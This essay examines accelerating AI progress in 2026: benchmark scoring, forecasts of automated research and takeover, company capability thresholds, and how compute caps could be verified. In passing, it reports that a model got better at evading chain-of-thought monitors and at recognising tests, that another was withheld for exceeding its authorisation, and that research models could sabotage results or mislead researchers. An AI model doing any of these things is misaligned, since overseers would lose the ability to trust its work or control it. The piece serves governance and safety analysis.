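The same arithmetic explains much of an earlier dispute. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models sometimes gained abilities abruptly as they grew. Small models did no better than chance at tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, but past a certain size, performance rose steeply. Wei and colleagues called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

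Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of the jumps. If a test gives credit only when every digit of an answer is right, a model that steadily gets better at single digits will score near zero for a long time, and then its score will rise quickly. When they gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two strict ways of scoring.

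Strict scoring does not explain every sudden jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities still appeared abruptly under smooth scoring, once a model's general error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Strict scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. Still, a developer who tracked partial credit would have had warning of many of these abilities, if someone had tested for them.

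### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its gain over Opus 4.6 on the company's capability index equaled about six months of earlier progress. The estimated acceleration depended heavily on where the new trend began. Anthropic calculated that progress was 1.86 times as fast if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. A single high score at the end of a short trend line can change its slope this much.

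Todd considered four explanations for the jump: it was a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its rivals, the company had used an unusually large amount of training compute, models were acquiring general skills for long tasks, or AI was already speeding up the research. He thought the first two were the most plausible, and noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, a sign that it was about five times as large. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI.

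Other analysts converted the Mythos score to Epoch's public index and found it roughly on trend. A reader pointed out in a comment on Todd's article that both charts use the same Anthropic data, so the conversion is not an independent check. It shows only that Mythos fits the trend for the best models from all companies, which is consistent with Anthropic catching up.

Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two releases were also above trend. The test was sensible, but outsiders could apply it only to Claude Opus 4.7 because the models needed to settle the question were unreleased. A larger model probably produced much of the jump in April, and the release schedule then hid a real change in the trend's slope.

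### ARC-AGI-3

The steepest rise in scores in 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. An AI must work out the rules and goals of small games by playing them without instructions. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the paper that introduced the test, reported a score of 0.5% for the best of the leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

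Part of this steepness comes from the scoring. The score for each level is the ratio of the moves a person needs to the moves the AI needs, squared. An AI that takes ten times as many moves as a person earns 1%, one that takes twice as many earns 25%, and one that takes a quarter more earns 64%. Once an AI is near human efficiency, modest savings in moves therefore raise its score a lot. The test was also new, so there was no earlier trend to break, and Epoch's broader index kept close to its usual pace over the same months.

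A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33 points between Opus 5 and Astra on the standard one. An estimate of the model's ability from a single harness could have been off by more than a generation of progress.

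Leading models still made a real gain, going from almost complete failure to fairly efficient play in under six months. A company that had tied a protection to this test would have had little time to prepare between the first sign of ability and a high score.

### Current forecasts

Opinion was already leaning towards a feedback loop before the evidence of 2026. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing" picture and expected much more gradual change.

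These are counts of opinions, not probabilities. A researcher can name something as an urgent risk and still think it unlikely. The sample was also far from random, since 182 researchers received invitations and 10 of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations.

Much shorter forecasts followed METR's report in November 2026. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had already brought its dates for automated coding forward by a year or more in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed. Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, the speedup they think METR's figures imply.

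In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the best of them and give up AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of their methods uses only simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and it gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But those histories come from the tail of a model that recent evidence had contradicted, and the group has not settled why the model was wrong.

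Their simplest method extends the recent pace of improvement in a straight line, with no explosion or further acceleration, and still reaches a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

Cotra extrapolates from the same METR report to superintelligence within a year. She infers a roughly tenfold gain today and argues that it would keep growing as better AI speeds up researchers further. She calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding. It does not include a probability for its assumptions.

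Christiano now expects advanced AI much sooner than he used to. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published on 16 November, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him saying that his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress.

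Besides METR's report, a surge of results in mathematics influenced Christiano. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI brought more advances in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and runs into more compute bottlenecks. He also says in his lectures that no quantitative model or comparable past event supports any particular number for the risk of a takeover.

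In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that a software-only feedback loop will produce about ten years of progress in six months, sometime within the next three years. He accepts that such a loop could start, but thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it would continue through many factors of ten before it faded. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such a jump at over 50%.

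| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Software-only explosion within three years | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil | Software-only explosion within three years | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down | About 33% |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
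| Paul Christiano | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | AI that can fully automate AI research, in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

Several of these numbers can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Christiano's 33% is conditional on nobody slowing down, while his figure of about 10% includes the chance that somebody does. Automating AI research is an earlier milestone than automating all white-collar work, and an AI takeover requires a system that tries to take over and succeeds. But some disagreements are real. Christiano gives superintelligence in one year a higher chance than Erdil gives an explosion in three, and different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

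The short forecasts are also less independent than their number suggests. Lifland and colleagues, Cotra and Christiano all rely heavily on METR's report, and would have to revise their estimates if the redacted evidence turned out to be weak. Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world of nonprofits where many of the premises remain contested and most people still expect extreme risks to be a few years away. In his survey of the new forecasts, Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

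Naam's doubts rest on the gap between benchmark scores and real work, but that gap is little evidence of how a system that had closed it would affect research. The forecasts support treating an explosion within three years as a serious possibility, but they are too scattered, and too dependent on one partly redacted report, to support a precise probability.

### Continuous progress and time to respond

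Christiano's change of view shows that the old dispute settles little. He can still believe that a slightly worse system comes before every powerful one while thinking that the powerful one may be a year away. But a superintelligence that soon could bring a fast takeoff by his economic test. The world economy has not yet doubled in four years, so if it doubled within a year of the superintelligence's arrival, the warning he described in 2018 would never have come.

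Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about how quickly AI would change the physical world. Many people who are not very worried expect human-level AI soon but expect those changes to be slow. She suggests asking how many years of human-pace progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each year once AI could do all their intellectual work. Two people can expect the same smooth growth in AI's abilities and give very different answers.

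Small differences in a model of continuous progress can also decide whether a safeguard arrives in time. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgement. The first is predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale, which developers can check. The second is knowing whether what they measured is worth having, which is mostly uncheckable. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model's forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything is June 2027. If AI improves at the second only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029.

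Progress is continuous on both paths. If people began building a safeguard in November 2026 and took two years, it would be ready three months early on the slower path and 17 months late on the faster one.

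## Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds in a written framework. The protections they promise help only if the company notices in time that a model is close to a threshold and can get the protections ready before the model reaches it.

### How a threshold works

To set a threshold, a company first describes the dangerous ability. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, a model reaches "Critical", the company's top level for cybersecurity, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

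The company then tests its models for early signs of the ability. Tests miss things, and models improve between one test and the next, so the company leaves a margin and acts while a model still seems to be below the level. It uses the time to add protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, closer monitoring, or better security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). Once the protections work, the company goes on building until its models near the next level.

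The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next capability threshold, or if the company had already put the stronger safeguards in place. If a model needed safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

OpenAI went through the same steps in August 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level below Critical. After testing Astra and consulting experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical. It spent the following weeks preparing protections for the release and confirmed the rating on 1 September. The margin worked as intended here, because OpenAI acted on its doubts without waiting for proof. Cybersecurity is a favourable case, though, because an attack on a test system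 either succeeds or fails.

### How speed breaks it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, records how the company has changed its testing rules. The early rules required a sixfold margin in effective compute, which combines growth in hardware with gains in software efficiency. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because it judged that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a margin should be. It still required a full round of tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, but it now required one for improvements made after the main training run every six months instead of every three. Anthropic had found that the three-month interval left staff too busy running tests to design better ones.

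The policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year. From that rate, one can calculate how long the old margin would last and how often the fourfold rule would require a test.

| Speed-up | Time to use up a sixfold margin | Time between fourfold tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (old pace) | 9.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 4.9 months | 3.8 months |
| 4 | 10.6 weeks | 8.2 weeks |
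| 10 | 30 days | 23 days |

A company that needs six months to build a protection could have it ready in time at the old pace of progress, but would be late if that pace doubled. The fourfold rule at least made tests more frequent as progress sped up. But at ten times the old pace, it would require a full round of tests every three weeks from a company that had found every three months too often.

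Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and this interval does not shrink when progress accelerates. Each report covers models up to a date that may be 30 days before publication. If the company starts using a model internally the day after that date, the model might not appear in a risk report for about seven months. Anthropic has also promised a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, so a slow or mistaken judgement would delay the analysis.

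According to a security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated by the summer, so it has to rely on staff surveys and expert judgement. Harder tests take people time to write, and the faster models improve, the sooner they saturate those too.

Building protections is usually the slowest step. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans "moonshot" projects to reach unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers, and a system that logs all critical AI development so that AI can search the records for sabotage and other problems. Nobody knows how long such research projects will take. METR learned of three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. At that rate, if a protection took a year to build, Anthropic would finish training about ten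 models in the meantime.

Companies can also take a long time to notice that a protection has failed. The August risk report disclosed a gap in the filters for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had not noticed for eleven months.

### The thresholds for AI research

AI research has its own threshold because automating it can help models reach all the other thresholds sooner. Anthropic's policy warns that faster AI progress could make every other threat it covers develop very quickly.

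OpenAI set its current levels for self-improvement when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Google DeepMind set out its levels in the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | A model or company reaches it when | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | the expected rate, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
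| OpenAI, High | the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | an AI agent becomes a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time, for several months | progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | the use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example twofold | progress in 2020–2024 |
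| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly comparable cost | the cost of the human team |

Three companies progressing at the same speed could reach different conclusions about whether they had crossed a threshold. A company moving 1.9 times as fast as before would be close to Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold. It would be far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level, although its AI assistants might have passed OpenAI's High level long before.

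Under OpenAI's Critical level, the fivefold pace must last for several months, which guards against a false alarm from one lucky model. But three months at that pace would bring 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the company had to conclude that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI could still act earlier if it judged that an agent had become a superhuman researcher. Anthropic's wording allows for more warning because the company can cross its threshold when it expects a doubling, before it observes one.

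Google's leaders have publicly described the kind of change their threshold covers. In the blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models. Neither gave a figure to compare with a twofold acceleration.

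### The dropped pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain capability threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February, and the new version does not contain that pledge.

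Anthropic's reason is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.

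An Anthropic employee, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the old pledge was never as firm as it looked. The company could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier editions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes the text fairly, but a company that drops a public pledge has to do so openly and explain why, which makes even a revocable pledge harder to break.

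The current policy promises delay in two situations, both of which apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
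- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but doesn't promise one. The threshold can therefore stop development only if the company also judges its rivals correctly. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Epoch's index in November placed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about level. With a rival that close, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody would soon follow. If its competitors are also careless, neither promise applies, even though a pause would be most useful in that kind of race.

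### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic's February risk report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed in its May review, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

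Part of METR's reassurance thus came from waiting. Three months of ordinary use in which nothing terrible happened is evidence about a model, but it is less useful when capabilities advance faster, because by the time it accumulates the company is using much stronger models.

Anthropic changed the definition of its threshold in April and again on 8 July, a week before the end of the period its August risk report covered. The July change settled how to treat cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level or slows. For example, if ideas became so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI's help restored that rate, AI would have doubled the pace, but the company would not have crossed the threshold.

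Anthropic justifies this by arguing that, if the two effects keep cancelling out, the trend should continue rather than accelerate. Acceleration is the right thing to measure for the other safeguards, since laws and inspections fall behind only when actual progress speeds up. But the reworded threshold has a weakness as a warning, because it would not register an AI contribution that doubles the pace. Such a contribution corresponds to a feedback loop of strength 0.5, already halfway to sustaining itself. Anthropic concedes that the onset of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

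Acceleration now crosses the threshold only if progress reaches double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's illustration, growth of ninefold a year would have to become 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough.

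The August report rated the risk from automated research as "low", and its public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

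Neither version was false, but a reader told "not yet" would assume that some time remained, while one told "plausibly already" would ask whether the protections were ready. A threshold at a round number encourages this problem, because an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is equally good evidence for being above or below the threshold. The public August factor also did not directly settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, because that factor compared the company's research with what it would be without AI, whereas the July definition compares progress with earlier rates.

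By 6 November, METR had found it plausible that July's models had crossed an early warning threshold, and Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration. Cotra argues that these conclusions fit the definition of dramatic acceleration, so Anthropic had already met the threshold. She considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

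The public evidence supports Cotra more clearly on the cause than on the doubling. The policy only requires it to be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the speedup, and METR's estimate of 80% is well above that. METR's main estimate is that progress sped up 1.9 times, but this compares recent models with Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR concedes may have been an unusually slow period. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period. If the company ever sustained 18 points a year on its capability index without much help from AI, rather than the 15 in METR's baseline, the threshold would be 36 points a year, well above the recent 29.

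However, the definition's wording supports Cotra's view. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it "observes or expects" the doubling, and a company that tells investors it may meet the threshold imminently is close to expecting it. Outsiders can't settle the question, because only Anthropic knows its fastest earlier rate and it has redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Crossing the threshold also affects how much outside scrutiny Anthropic must accept. If a report covers a model over the threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer read the full text. Before then, outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, requests it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so when the August report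 came out. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. But the requirement depends on Anthropic's own finding that it has crossed the threshold, which is the finding that most needs an independent check.

### OpenAI's High rating

On 17 November OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. OpenAI calls Astra the first model with this rating that it has released externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier.

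OpenAI based the rating on five main tests. Models had to find out why real experiments at the company had failed, write fast programs for an OpenAI chip, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained model on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. therandomarchivist reports that in the training-speed test, Astra cut training time by 43% on average and Sol by 15%.

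By contrast, Mowshowitz found very little difference between the two models on OpenAI's own version of the capability index. A company that relied on a broad index would have had trouble telling them apart, even though they fell on opposite sides of a threshold. He also thinks five tests are adequate only alongside the experience of staff who use the models.

OpenAI responded to the rating by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tightening containment during internal training and testing, and it released Astra the same day. It also described how a model that helps with research could do harm, for instance by altering test results, planting flaws in research software or misleading researchers about experiments. Such sabotage could look like ordinary work and weaken the safety of later models.

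The new model's abilities at the High level called for more monitoring, but the documentation warns that in some tests the model was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's protections are real but would probably not be enough when they mattered most.

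Incidents, rather than the self-improvement threshold, caused OpenAI's sharpest interruptions to releases and training that autumn. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

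### The case for keeping thresholds

Thresholds have nevertheless started arguments about whether companies have crossed them, which an index of capabilities could not have done. A measured speed-up of 1.9 mattered because Anthropic had set its threshold at a doubling of progress. That threshold meant the company had to tell investors that it might be about to cross it, METR could say how close it was, and Cotra could argue from the company's own words that it already had. OpenAI likewise had to give Astra a rating that others could dispute. These arguments began while people still did much of the research, so the thresholds have partly served their purpose before full automation.

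The argument also came early enough for the companies to improve their protections. Whether they do is up to them, since the November dispute did not trigger a deadline under either framework. According to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that frameworks like these may have to become widely mandated standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He thinks development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allows, and that companies should be ready to coordinate a slowdown.

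Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic concludes in that report that a model has crossed the threshold, and heavily redacts the public version, it must submit the report to outside review and will ask for the reviewers' comments within 30 days. METR's review of the August report appeared twelve weeks after the report.

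## Compute limits when software improves

An AI company decides for itself whether it has crossed its own capability threshold. Rival governments would not accept that from each other, so an agreement between them needs a limit that each can check on the other's territory. Most proposals limit compute because algorithms and data fit on a disk, while a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

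Compute is only a stand-in for what governments care about. Ideally they would ask whether a developer had shown its model was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets that goal aside because the field does not yet understand safety well enough, and relies instead on the amount of compute used in the main training run.

### Checking an agreement through hardware

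In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that every organisation with a large cluster of AI chips report, in confidence, which chips it owns and what it ran on them. Inspectors would then check that the organisation ran what it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the same chips did nothing else, and that nobody had a hidden cluster. A cheat needs a gap in only one of these checks, so the system is roughly as strong as the weakest of them.

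The search for hidden clusters starts with counting chips. Few companies can make them, so those companies' records show where most chips went. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would add mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence work, inspections of suspected sites, and tracking of new chips from the factory onwards.

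Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can work out the largest training run it could have done in a given time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them need at least 12 days to do 10^24 FLOP. If a company declares work that would take its chips half the month, but power meters show that they ran all month, the declaration is incomplete.

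Confirming what the chips were doing is harder, because no company wants to show a rival country its code and model weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. While the chips run, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that identifies the data without revealing them. The operator later loads the data into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard. If the data match the string, the operator cannot have swapped them. Programs inside the centre can then test whether the work obeyed the rules and report only the result to the inspectors.

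Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. They designed the layers for large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The last column gives their view of whether each layer could also police small-scale use of a frontier model.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Small-scale use |
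|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their own activity | Severe security problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips | Possibly |
| Network taps | Devices intercept traffic between chips and compare it with declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Possibly |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work adds up | Inspectors need trusted clusters to re-run some of the work | Unlikely |
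| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet | Unlikely |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully | Unlikely |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected projects | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings | Unlikely |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation, but technical verification methods are not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. New security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Separate devices, such as network taps, might take as little as several months to design, build and install. If AI progress doubled in pace, five years of preparation would see as much progress as ten years at the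 old pace.

Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, and they intend their methods to work anyway. Inspectors could probably still establish that a training run stayed under 10^24 FLOP, but that would no longer tell them much about what the resulting model could do. Baker and colleagues also separate checking compliance with a rule from choosing a rule that achieves its purpose, and they leave that choice to other research.

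### How long a cap lasts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and countries cap training runs at 10^25. The cap has a tenfold margin, M = 10. If better software cuts the compute needed for that ability g-fold every year, the requirement after t years is 10^26 / g^t. The cap stops working when g^t equals M:

time until software overtakes the cap = ln M / ln g years

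At g = 3, the compute needed for the ability falls to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. It drops below the cap about five weeks later.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time for the requirement to halve | Cap lasts, tenfold margin | Cap lasts, hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
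| 16-fold | 3 months | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Setting a compute cap a hundred times below the danger level instead of ten times only doubles how long the cap lasts, and it forbids many more harmless models.

Scher and colleagues take the figure of 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which measured how quickly the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given ability has fallen. The 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use is newer and makes g slightly more than 6. Chan and colleagues also cite a much faster fall, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, in the price of using a model with a given ability. That figure does not belong in the formula because it concerns running models rather than training them, and because cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. The ninefold yearly growth in effective compute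 that Anthropic uses as its example does not belong there either, because it includes the growth in training runs.

The rates of 16 and 60 illustrate acceleration and are not estimates. If training efficiency doubled every three months instead of every 4.5, g would be 16, which would take only a 1.5-fold speed-up in software progress. A speed-up of about 2.2 would bring g to 60. A speed-up divides the life of the cap by the same factor, so at the slower historical rate of g = 3, a tenfold speed-up shortens it from 2.1 years to about two and a half months.

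The formula also assumes steady progress, but some improvements arrive all at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. An innovation of that size would shrink a tenfold margin to 1.4, which would last less than four months at g = 3. Inspectors could see steady progress weakening the cap, but they might get no warning of another jump that large.

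A commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* replies that abrupt improvements that work far below frontier scale have been rare. The commenter would worry more if there were reason to expect much more effort to find them. Automated research would be such a reason, unless the agreement also restrained it.

Developers can also shrink the margin without any new discovery. Training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one can have the same effect as several times as much compute, and a cap that counts only the operations in the small run doesn't include this gain. If the gain were fourfold, a tenfold margin would fall to 2.5, and at g = 3 the cap would last 10 months instead of 25.

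### Research on existing chips

A cap on training runs does not limit what a company does with a model it has already trained. The millions of automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would run on existing chips. They could run small experiments and train the finished model further, keeping every run below the cap.

Scher and colleagues anticipate part of this problem in their draft. Inspectors would first determine whether chips were training new models or running existing ones, which is called inference. Countries would mostly leave inference alone. But Scher and colleagues warn that this works only if countries act before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development. After that, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

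The draft came out in November 2025. A year later METR credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, although people still led most of the work. Inspectors may therefore soon be unable to ignore inference, if they aren't already.

Controlling inference is difficult because automated research can look like ordinary use of a model. A programmer at a bank and an AI agent improving its successor may both use the same model, on the same chips, to fix the same kind of bug. Inspectors can't distinguish the two by measuring power use. They would have to examine the requests and answers, which may contain customers' private data and company secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) does include how people use a model after training among the things that verification might cover.

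The neutral data centre could examine such records without showing them to anyone. But somebody would first have to write a test for forbidden research, which would be difficult because the same work can have other uses. Faster matrix multiplication, for example, helps train the next model and also helps weather forecasters. A company could also try to evade the test by splitting a project into harmless-looking pieces and sending them through many accounts.

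Inspectors may find it easier to check how much compute a company uses than what it uses the compute for. A company that uses half its chips to serve millions of customers has a different pattern of use from one that gives them all to its own agents. An agreement could limit the share of compute that a company uses internally, and inspectors could look for a few accounts with enormous use. These checks would miss small projects, but small projects would not have enough compute to run millions of automated researchers.

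Chan and colleagues propose a related measure, in which governments and data-centre operators prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads. A pause can be less precise than a permanent ban, because a legitimate customer paused by mistake loses a few days' work. Still, the operator has to know which workloads to stop, and a developer that owns its data centres would have to pause its own work.

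### Limiting total compute

Research needs chips for experiments, so limiting a country's or company's total compute, rather than the compute for single training runs, should slow software progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. The horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and in the model their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too.

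Their model, however, assumes that a software intelligence explosion cannot happen, so it cannot show whether a limit on compute would prevent one. Models that allow an explosion, such as those of Davidson and Houlden and of Eth and Davidson, already hold compute fixed. If countries froze compute at its current level, they would create the conditions these models assume.

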